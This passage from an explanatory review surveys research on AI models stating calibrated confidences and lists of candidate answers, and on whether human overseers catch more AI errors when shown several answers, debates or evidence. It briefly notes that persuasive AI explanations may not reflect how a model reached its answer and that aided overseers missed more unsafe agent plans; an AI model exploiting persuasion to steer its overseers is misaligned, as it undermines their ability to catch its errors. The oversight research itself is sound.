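Asking for a full distribution cut calibration error by roughly half or more and changed accuracy by about two points at most. For GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice questions, AUROC also rose from 0.648 to 0.760, so the model's confidence must have fallen more on its wrong answers than on its right ones. This is the best evidence that a list in a single reply can do more than make a model less confident in general. The effect was much weaker in the smaller model. Its ECE on multiple-choice questions fell by more than half but its AUROC barely changed, which is close to what would happen if its confidence fell equally on all answers.

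Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. Without the "None of the above" option, Qwen3-4B's ECE on open questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501 and its AUROC fell from 0.681 to 0.597. GPT-4.1's ECE rose only from 0.100 to 0.126. A small model often fails to list the right answer, and without that option it has to divide all the probability among wrong answers.

Dropping the requirement that the numbers add up to 100% also made calibration worse. The researchers repaired most of this by dividing each number by the total afterwards. On multiple-choice questions, this gave better calibration than having the model make the numbers add up (a calibration error of 0.109 against 0.136 for GPT-4.1). But on open questions, it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.674 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.718 when the model distributed the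 probability itself. The arithmetic alone seems to account for much of the gain in calibration, while the gain in discrimination seems to depend more on the model's reasoning about the answers.

A full distribution takes more words than a single answer, but it can save computation when combined with sampling. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues sampled up to 16 replies per question and added up the confidence each answer received. When each reply gave a full distribution, they matched the strongest competing method's best Brier score with about a sixth of the computation.

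They also trained models with each kind of prompt, using a reward of one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. At 90% confidence, a right answer earned 0.99 and a wrong one lost 0.81. A distribution that didn't add up to 100% lost a full point. After training, Qwen3-4B's ECE on open questions was 0.254 with one answer, 0.153 with two guesses and 0.093 with a distribution. The AUROC was about 0.75 for all three, so the distribution made the trained model better calibrated on these questions but no better at showing which answers were wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the distribution still did better than a single answer on both measures.

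### Mathematics problems

The method did worse on mathematics. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B olympiad problems, asking for a distribution instead of a single answer lowered accuracy from 73% to 67%, raised ECE from 0.239 to 0.305 and lowered AUROC from 0.741 to 0.653. They attribute this to the way a model solves such problems, step by step, with each step usually either right or wrong. Someone trying to remember a singer's first album may hesitate between two answers, but a calculation produces only one. Training removed the loss of accuracy and lowered ECE to 0.205, slightly better than the trained single-answer version.

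*Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drawback with a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on problems from four mathematics competitions. The table shows the average results.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning, no confidence | 57.5% | n/a | n/a |
| One answer with confidence | 51.5% | 0.402 | 0.84 |
| Several guesses | 44.9% | 0.321 | 0.84 |
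| Full distribution | 49.1% | 0.324 | 0.82 |

Asking for a single confidence lowered accuracy, and asking for several guesses lowered it by another seven points. The researchers calculated ECE and AUROC on samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so if the model was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.402 means an average confidence of about 90%, and 0.321 means about 82%. The model became about eight points less confident, but it was still far too confident and no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

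Xu and colleagues tested a prompt for five candidate answers as one baseline for their own method, and its results were inconsistent. On the school word problems in GSM8K, asking for five candidates instead of one answer lowered accuracy from 76% to 59% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 53% to 7% for Mistral 7B. On an easier dataset, Qwen's accuracy rose from 78% to 83% and its ECE fell from 0.192 to 0.143, while Mistral did worse on both measures. These are small, old models, and a drop as large as Mistral's probably reflects trouble following the format more than the effect of considering alternatives. Still, the results are a reason to check how a prompt affects accuracy before adopting it to improve calibration.

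### Varied answers and calibrated answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use a very similar prompt for a different purpose, to get more varied responses. A chatbot asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee tends to tell much the same joke each time. The researchers instead ask the model for five responses, each with a probability, sampled at random from everything it might say.

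They blame the repetition partly on the people who rate answers during training. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, the raters tended to find the more typical wording more helpful. Zhang and colleagues show what this does to a model trained to please such raters. Where several answers are equally good, the chance of each one after training is proportional to its original chance raised to a power:

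new probability ∝ (original probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is how strongly raters prefer typical text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. Any preference for typical text makes γ greater than 1. If γ were 2, three equally good answers with original chances of 60%, 30% and 10% would end up with 78%, 20% and 2%. This might also help explain why GPT-4.1 so often gave the same wrong answer in Ding's audit, although the derivation covers answers of equal quality rather than right and wrong ones.

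Asking for a set of responses with probabilities recovers some of the lost variety. In creative writing, it made the responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. Zhang and colleagues also tested this prompt on 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as naming a US state. The prompt increased the share of all valid answers that appeared, and nearly all the answers given were still correct.

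Asking for probabilities may not be necessary to get a model to cover most of the valid answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared a prompt telling a model to list every answer with the same prompt plus a request for probabilities. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers without the request and 87.2% with it. A small Llama model covered 92.4% without it and 93.8% with it.

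The probabilities in verbalized sampling also don't measure confidence. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed the US states with probabilities, the average probabilities over ten trials closely matched how often each state's name appeared in a large collection of training text. That is good if the aim is to reproduce the variety in the text, but every state is a correct answer, so a calibrated confidence would be 100% for each.

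The same confusion could do harm with a diagnosis. Medical writing about swollen calves may mention clots far more often than strains because clots are dangerous, even if strains are more common among patients. A model that reproduced the text's proportions would overstate the chance of a clot. One version of the prompt limits the model to responses with a probability below 10%. This could be a good way to find an overlooked possibility, but the numbers are low because the prompt requires it, so an overseer shouldn't read them as the chance that each answer is right.

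### Options that include the right answer

One of the largest improvements in calibration comes from a study that supplied the alternative answers with the question. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested six models on 4,326 short factual questions, first on their own and then with four options: the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o mini, one of the six models. With the options, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 73%.

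The rise in accuracy explains nearly all of the fall in ECE. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. This gives GPT-4o an average confidence of about 80% without options and 77% with them. GPT-4-turbo stayed at about 82% while its accuracy rose from 20% to 65%. These figures are rough because the models were sometimes underconfident at low levels of confidence, but they suggest that seeing rival answers barely reduced the models' confidence. The options made the questions easier, and GPT-4o's new accuracy happened to be close to the models' usual confidence of around 80%.

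The results for the smaller models support the same point. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 5% to 44% and its ECE fell from 0.810 to 0.361, but random guessing among four options would get 25% right. An overseer who already had the right answer on a list of four wouldn't need a model to supply it.

In the Berlin checklist experiment, incomplete checklists raised the students' confidence but not their accuracy. Chhikara's design has no equivalent of those checklists, because the right answer was always among the four options. To learn how comparing alternatives affects a model, Chhikara would also have needed some questions where all four options were wrong, or where the options were the model's own guesses. Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because all their prompts came with the same options, so the right answer's presence can't explain why one prompt gave better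 calibrated confidences than another.

### Five estimates of one probability

Most of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Jhang's October 2026 study tested 15 combinations of models and settings, including newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model gave five estimates of the probability that one statement was true, with a weight for each, rather than several rival answers. Jhang then took the weighted average of the estimates.

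The task was to update a probability given new information. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should lower that probability. Each item had a short scene, a statement about it, and two new sentences, one making the statement more likely and the other less likely. Jhang asked for the probability before and after each new sentence, in separate calls, and measured how far it moved in the right direction. The table gives results for five of the 15 combinations. Answers of 5% or less, or 95% or more, count as extreme.

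| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 points | 24.6 points |
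| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 points | 22.5 points |

Asking for five estimates reduced the share of extreme answers in all 15 combinations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. The effect on sensitivity to new evidence varied much more, from a loss of 13.7 points for OLMo-2 to a gain of 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, though that gain could be chance. The small models in the table gave less extreme answers with five estimates, but they also responded less accurately to the evidence. Qwen3-8B moved in the wrong direction after 34% of the strengthening sentences when giving five estimates, compared with 14% when giving one. In some of these cases, it had not moved at all when giving one estimate.

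Part of the loss comes from averaging, which pulls widely spread estimates toward the middle. When Jhang recalculated the results using only the estimate the model had weighted most, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b moved 1.7 points further than with a single estimate, instead of 2.3 points less. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the top-weighted estimate responded most to the new evidence and an unweighted average responded least, so the weights were somewhat informative. Jhang tried these alternatives after seeing the main results, and they didn't eliminate the loss for OLMo-2.

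None of this shows whether the five estimates were better calibrated. The people who wrote the new sentences recorded only whether each one should raise or lower the probability, not what the probability should be. Giving 88% instead of 97% improves calibration if such statements are true 85% of the time, but worsens it if they are true 99% of the time.

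## Training models to give calibrated lists

Prompting a model for several answers doesn't undo what its training rewarded. Developers often improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a question several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. On questions with checkable answers, the usual reward is one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so the model gains nothing by offering a second possible answer or saying how sure it is. Researchers have recently tried rewarding models for both.

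### Why rewarding one right answer narrows the rest

Suppose many patients with a swollen calf have notes that look alike, but 60% have a strain, 30% a clot and 10% an infection. A model that gave each diagnosis at those rates would be right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time, while one that always answered "strain" would be right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes a model toward giving the same answer for everyone. If asked ten times, it would then answer "strain" every time, with no sign that 40% of the patients have something else.

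Training also narrows a model's answers when several are right. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which a model's most common right answers appear in more attempts, so training reinforces them more often and they become more common still. If a model gives one right answer 60% of the time and another 20%, the simplest form of this training reinforces the first three times as strongly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter math model for 20 passes through the same problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, the share of hard test problems it solved in one attempt rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

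Reinforcement learning may reduce variety mostly in how a model reaches an answer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the average number of distinct openings among a model's replies to a question fell from 15.6 to 3.2 after reinforcement learning, but the number of distinct final answers fell only from 9.42 to 7.98.

Researchers disagree about whether this training also lets a model solve new problems. Chen and colleagues found that after training, the model could solve some problems that the original had failed in all 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve a larger number of others. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) concludes that training mostly makes a model reliable on problems it could already solve given enough attempts. It attributes part of the disagreement to how the original model is tested. On 50 hard problems, training seemed to add 36 points when the original model had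 to answer without reasoning first.

### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence with its answer and subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is right 70% of the time, stating 90% confidence gives an average reward of 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, while stating 70% gives 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49. In general, the best confidence to state is the true chance of being right, p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

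The logarithmic score, another standard penalty for miscalibration, lacks this second property because it has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. With it, an answer that has a 25% chance of being right earns an average of −0.31 even at the correct confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues showed this effect in a game where a model had to predict the next draw from five options. Trained with the logarithmic score, the model gave an invalid answer at zero confidence almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right. With the squared penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. Training with the logarithmic score did not cause this failure on factual questions, so the danger depends on the task.

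The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and separately on math problems.

| Test | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | With confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
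| | With confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | With confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

AUROC rose, so this was more than a general drop in confidence. But it rose less in two other models trained on HotpotQA, from 0.51 to 0.58 for OLMo-2 7B and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Qwen3-8B. A second model trained only to judge the first model's answers did almost as well on HotpotQA and better on math, where its AUROC was 0.78, but this approach requires running two models.

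The HotpotQA prompt also told the model to write an analysis of where it might be wrong, including other approaches that could lead to different answers. This is similar to writing a reason against one's own answer. Adding the analysis lowered the ordinarily trained model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis and 0.03 with it. Most of the improvement came from the reward, although that model had practiced writing the analysis during training.

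### Rewarding three answers at once

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the reward to a list. The model reasons once, then gives a fixed number of answers with a confidence for each:

reward = number of correct answers − average of (confidence − correct)²

In one of the paper's examples, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood, and the model gives tuberculosis a probability of 0.4, pneumonia 0.3 and bronchitis 0.3. If only tuberculosis is correct, the squared errors are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.09. Their average is 0.18, so the reward is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. The table compares this with the reward for giving each diagnosis 0.1.

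| Confidences | Only the first is right | None is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.82 | −0.11 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.72 | −0.01 |

If these are the only two outcomes, the higher confidences earn more reward on average when the first diagnosis is right more than about 52% of the time. But the choice of confidences changes the reward by only about 0.1 either way, while finding a right answer adds a full point. Averaging also weakens the penalty for each mistake, reducing it for a wrong answer at 90% confidence from 0.81 on its own to 0.27 as one of three.

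A list that repeats an answer gets no reward. On questions with only one right answer, the model also loses reward if its confidences total more than 100%. It loses none for a total below 100%, so it can show that the right answer may be missing from the list.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give either one answer or three, on three tasks:

- In DDXPlus, the model reads a patient's symptoms and names plausible conditions. The reference list for one man who was coughing up blood had nine, from pneumonia to acid reflux. A confidence of 40% therefore means a 40% chance of being on that list, which is different from a 40% chance that the patient has the disease.
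- In a version of HotpotQA, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer are missing. Each question has one right answer.
- In MBPP, the model writes short Python programs, and several different programs can be correct.

The next table compares the single-answer model with the three-answer model, both trained with the confidence reward. The researchers sampled the single-answer model three times to get three answers from it.

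| | Diagnosis, one | Diagnosis, three | Questions, one | Questions, three | Coding, one | Coding, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage measure | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1.38 |
| Top answer right | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Top-answer ECE | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Top-answer Brier score | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Tokens for all three answers | 1,378 | 510 | 1,782 | 622 | 518 | 251 |

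Puri and colleagues define coverage as the share of the three answers that are right, but one of the coding figures is above 1, so those figures must be counts. The figures are therefore safest to compare within a task. Coverage rose in all three tasks, and the three-answer model used less than half as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce) because it didn't have to repeat its reasoning. Prompting alone was not enough, since the single-answer diagnosis model had a coverage of only 0.49 when asked for a list.

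On diagnosis, however, the accuracy of the top answer fell by 12 points. One likely reason is that the reward is the same whether the right diagnosis is listed first or third. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a reward that is higher when the right diagnosis comes earlier and the list is shorter, which should discourage poor ordering and padding. The better coverage may help a doctor who will test for all three conditions, but a doctor who acts on the first would be worse off.

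The calibration scores for diagnosis are also less impressive than they look. A model that gave every top diagnosis the same confidence, equal to its accuracy, would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.25 in both columns. The actual Brier scores were 0.24, so the confidences apparently did little to distinguish correct top diagnoses from wrong ones. Puri and colleagues did not report AUROC, which would have measured this distinction directly.

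Another approach keeps the answers in separate attempts and rewards variety across them. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) divides the credit for a correct diagnosis by the number of attempts that gave it. If four attempts correctly predict pneumonia and one correctly predicts heart failure, each pneumonia prediction gets a quarter of a point and the heart failure prediction gets a full point. This removes the advantage of repeating a common answer, but it doesn't reward the model for stating how likely each diagnosis is.

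### Separating the reward from the list

Puri and colleagues also trained both versions without the confidence reward, which shows what each change did alone. The figures are the ECE of the top answer.

| Task | One answer, correctness only | Three answers, correctness only | One answer, with confidence | Three answers, with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
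| Questions | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Coding | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

Without the confidence reward, training on lists improved calibration on all three tasks, though barely on coding. But on diagnosis and the questions, training on single answers with the confidence reward gave much better calibration. With that reward, using lists barely changed calibration on diagnosis and more than doubled the calibration error on the questions.

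Once the confidence reward had been added, the list clearly helped only in coding. Even there, the model probably didn't become less confident. Its ECE fell by 16 points while the accuracy of its top program rose by 21, so most of the improvement seems to have come from writing better programs. That is a real benefit, but these experiments provide little evidence that comparing three answers taught a model how much to trust the first.

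### Confidences that add up to 100% anyway

Puri and colleagues attribute the bad result on the questions to a tendency the model had before training. It tends to give confidences that add up to 100% across a list, even when the right answer is probably missing. If three confidences total 100%, the highest must be at least 33%, but the top answer was right only 19% of the time, so a model with this tendency will be overconfident.

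The habit of giving totals of 100% can't have been universal. The lists contained the right answer for 27% of the questions, so totals of 100% would have been 73 points too high. The reported error was 44 points, which suggests that the totals averaged about 70%, still far too high. Puri and colleagues based their explanation on inspecting the model's answers and did not test it by changing the habit.

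They expected that training might correct the habit, since lower totals would earn more reward on such questions, but it didn't. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, offer a reason from their work on single answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only responses the model produces, and they prove that the push toward any confidence level is proportional to how often the model states it. Before training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. When they trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. On the final tests, however, the trained model had a higher AUROC than the original.

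To correct this, they first widen the range of confidences by fine-tuning the model on its own responses with new confidences attached. Each new confidence is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem in 10 of 50 attempts, a right response gets 60% and a wrong one 10%, so the average over all 50 is still 20%. The training uses equal numbers of examples at each level of confidence. Adding this step before reinforcement learning lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on math and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. It raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863 on math and from 0.694 to 0.713 on other subjects. Fine-tuning on lists with a wide range of totals might correct the habit in the same way, but these experiments covered only single answers.

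It may be easier to make the habit harmless by adding a "none of these" entry for the leftover probability, as Xu and colleagues do when combining separate samples. Wang, Ma and Liu found that full distributions, which include such an entry on open questions, still gave better confidence scores than single answers after reinforcement learning. Their questions and model differed from Puri and colleagues', so the entry may not explain why a list helped in their study and hurt in Puri and colleagues'.

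*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims more directly at discrimination by comparing answers to different questions. Its method sorts recent answers by confidence and finds the largest group at the top whose error rate stays within a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, the useful labels in the worked example would let an overseer accept 60 of the 100 answers unchecked, because 54 of those 60 are right. Labeling every answer 70% would be perfectly calibrated but would not identify any such group. A reward based on the group's size would therefore favor confidence labels that save an overseer work. However, the method deals with one answer per question rather than a list.

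In the experiments by Damani, Puri and Wang and their colleagues, all the models trained with a confidence reward had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. *MedAction* (2026) reports reinforcement learning for diagnosis on a 27-billion-parameter model and finds that the benefit grows with model size. But its reward for the diagnosis depended only on whether the diagnosis was right, so this kind of training may help larger models find more right answers without making them better at judging which answers to trust.

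## Whether overseers catch more errors when shown several AI answers

Even a well-calibrated model makes mistakes that overseers need to catch. Seeing a second answer might make them less likely to settle on the first. Suppose a nurse checks diagnoses from an AI system, which reports that a patient with a swollen calf has a muscle strain and gives a sensible reason. The nurse has little cause to look for another explanation. If the system also lists a blood clot, the nurse can compare the two and may remember that the patient has just taken a long flight.

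Both answers come from the same system, so both may be wrong. If the leg is infected, the nurse has two wrong answers to choose from, each with a plausible explanation, and may not think of a third. Even if the second answer is right, the nurse has to recognize it, and the Irish medical students often failed to recognize the right answer in lists they had written themselves.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether overseers catch errors. It is more useful to measure how often they are right when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. An overseer who accepts every answer is right 70% of the time but catches no errors. Another overseer, working alone, correctly answers 50 of those 70 questions and 15 of the 30 that the system got wrong. This overseer is right only 65% of the time but could correct 15 of the system's errors.

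### Two answers from one model

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people who answered questions unaided with 46 others who saw the two likeliest answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a short explanation of each. Both groups could use the internet. The questions were the ones the model was least sure about. Some were about long stories, graduate-level science or facts that take some searching to find. Others showed a conversation and asked whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. The table gives the results for 122 test questions, with three people's answers to each.

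| Questions | Unaided | With two AI answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |
| The 46 that GPT-5-mini got right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| The 76 that GPT-5-mini got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |

GPT-5-mini alone got 37.7% right, and people who saw its suggestions beat it by the equivalent of two ratings out of 366. Most of their improvement came on questions the model had got right, and the 5.3-point gain on the questions it got wrong could be chance. The overall gain also shrinks when each question is scored by the majority answer of its three raters, with accuracy rising from 35.2% to 38.5%, or four more questions.

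When the model was wrong, people took one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, presumably because the second suggestion was correct, and in 29% of the cases where they rejected both. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, although people were on average no less accurate on these questions than the unaided group, which got four out of five wrong. Seeing two answers did little to help people catch the model's errors.

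The suggestions made answers worse on some questions. On 15 of the full set of 191 low-confidence questions, neither suggestion was right, and most unaided people answered correctly while most people with suggestions did not. Eight of those 15 were fact-finding questions. Xu and colleagues think people used the suggestions as a shortcut on tedious tasks. But on questions about long stories, a suggestion gave people something specific to look for in the text, and individual accuracy rose from 35% to 54%.

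The researchers also report that people anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when it was right. They base this on reading 20 questions on which most people had passed over a correct suggestion. The pattern appeared in two of the question sets, which supplied only seven of the 20. The observation is plausible but far from a measured effect.

All the participants were lay people, and Xu and colleagues warn that experts might do much better, especially on the science questions. The experiment also used only one model, and only questions on which that model had low confidence. An overseer may find a confident mistake harder to reject. Selecting questions by confidence also doesn't always find the mistakes. On the three sets of conversations about deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance.

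### Three answers in random order

Shuffling the answers should help if people fix on whichever comes first. Shi, Christ and colleagues did this in a much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026). People saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short explanation, but not Sonnet's ranking of the answers or its confidence. The 3,957 questions included judging whether an AI system was lying and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. At least three people answered each question, and the study used their most common answer.

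Accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the three answers. But it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone. The next table converts these results to correct answers per 100 questions.

| | Sonnet right (about 65) | Sonnet wrong (about 35) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 50 | 13 | 63 |
| People with three answers | 55 | 7 | 62 |

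With the list, people gained about five correct answers on questions Sonnet got right and lost about six on questions it got wrong. The total barely changed, but the list nearly halved the number of errors these people could have corrected.

When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying, and 16% on a set about which of two replies a person had preferred. The order was random, so a habit of taking the first answer can't explain this. People may have shared Sonnet's mistakes, and Sonnet may also have written a better case for the answer it favored. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis on different ways of explaining a single answer, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting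 how the model reached its decision. A convincing paragraph beside each candidate may therefore do little to help an overseer decide which one to trust.

The effect also varied widely between tasks. Seeing the three answers raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about legal and medical differences between groups of people, but lowered it by 26 points on fact-finding questions. Part of that drop probably came from bad advice, because the version of Sonnet that wrote the answers could not search the web. More worrying for safety, people correctly judged 81.2% of detailed unsafe plans when shown the answers, down from 89.7% without them.

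Shi and colleagues ran the aided and unaided conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so some of the difference between the conditions may come from who took part. They also sorted questions by whether Sonnet's separate answer was right, and that answer sometimes differed from the top candidate on its list.

Neither experiment had a group that saw a single AI answer, so they compared people given a list with people given no help and did not test the hope that two answers would be safer than one. Among radiologists advised by GPT-4, those shown five diagnoses repeated a wrong first answer more often than those shown one.

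### Second opinions

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) showed people movie reviews with an AI model's recommendation and asked them to decide whether each review was positive or negative. Some people also saw a second opinion on every review. Compared with people who saw only the recommendation, this group followed the AI less often both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy was not significantly different.

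The first experiment had 428 participants and used other people's judgments as the second opinions. In the second experiment, some of the 516 participants were told that the opinions came from another AI model. The results were similar, so the content of the opinion seems to matter more than its source.

A second opinion can correct some of an AI's errors without raising overall accuracy. Suppose the AI judges 80 of 100 reviews correctly, and the second opinion disagrees with it on 10 of its 20 errors and 10 of its 80 correct answers. Someone who always follows the second opinion would fix 10 errors but make 10 new ones, so 80 answers would still be correct. Lu and colleagues found that frequent disagreement with correct recommendations was a key reason the second opinions did not help more.

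In a third experiment, 336 participants could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. This is weaker evidence because the people who chose to ask may have been more careful to begin with.

Second opinions have an advantage over a list from one model because they disagree only some of the time, so disagreement can be a sign that something is wrong. A model told to give three answers will supply two alternatives to its preferred one even when it has no real doubt, so an overseer learns nothing from their presence. Judging a movie review is also much easier than answering most of the questions in the other two studies, and people who can do a task themselves are better able to settle a disagreement.

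### Two models arguing for rival answers

Debate also has a separate model argue for each answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two-option questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, since surpassed by many newer models, had the full story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The human judges had not read the story and saw only the arguments, with quotations that a tool had checked against the text.

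The judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with a single model arguing for one answer, and 60% with no help. But the single model argued for the wrong answer half the time. A real assistant is usually right more often than that, so the ten-point difference probably overstates the benefit of debate.

Khan and colleagues reviewed the judges' mistakes. With a single adviser, 74% of the mistakes involved a judge failing to get an adviser with the wrong answer to reveal quotations that would have shown it was wrong. In a debate, the opposing model can produce those quotations, but 67% of the mistakes in debates involved a poor choice of quotations by the model defending the right answer.

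Debate also partly addresses the worry that showing two answers gives an AI system two chances to mislead. In tests with language models as judges, the judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. Persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, at least when both could quote a text that neither could alter. Judges were less accurate without the quotations.

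The human results come from 21 judges and 47 questions. Every question had a correct answer among its two options, so the judges never had to notice that both were wrong. Both answers were wrong on many of Xu and colleagues' questions.

Debate was less successful in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study. People checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, sometimes with help from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison covered 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure. One group saw two complete reports on each sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was not. This group did no worse than an unaided group when the fact-checker was wrong, so the opposing reports did not lead to overreliance. But it also did no better when the fact-checker was right. Jain and colleagues suggest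 that people may have ignored the reports.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their different results. Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't read the story, so they needed information that the debaters had. The people checking Gemini's sentences could research them online, and they saw one round of argument instead of three. Parrish and colleagues also found no benefit in their 2022 experiments, which used human debaters and one or two rounds. Shi and colleagues, summarizing the research, conclude that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

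### Evidence instead of answers

Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 people each. Besides the debate, they varied whether people saw the fact-checker's search results, the quotations it had selected, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The table shows four of the groups.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the fact-checker was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
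| Nothing from the fact-checker | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with nothing |
| Two opposing reports | No significant change | No significant change |

Search results and quotations were the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. They helped when the AI fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right, but led people to rely on it too much when it was wrong. Quotations can be useful even when the AI misinterprets them, because readers can still reach their own conclusions.

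People given opposing reports along with search results and quotations did significantly worse than people given only the search results and quotations. This suggests that two rival verdicts can cancel the benefit of the evidence that comes with them. People may have given up on reading two long reports, or taken the disagreement as a sign that nobody could know.

The evidence also helped a combined system, which used the fact-checker's verdict when the fact-checker's confidence was high and the majority view of several people otherwise. The system's accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 91.3% when those people had the search results and quotations and 89.3% when they had no help. The fact-checker's accuracy on its own was 87.7%.

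The benefit did not last into a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice. Unaided individuals' accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences. The fact-checker's full report, with its verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate than they were without help. Testing any kind of assistance on beginners may therefore be a poor guide to how it will work for people who check AI answers every day.

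### Prompting overseers to question an answer

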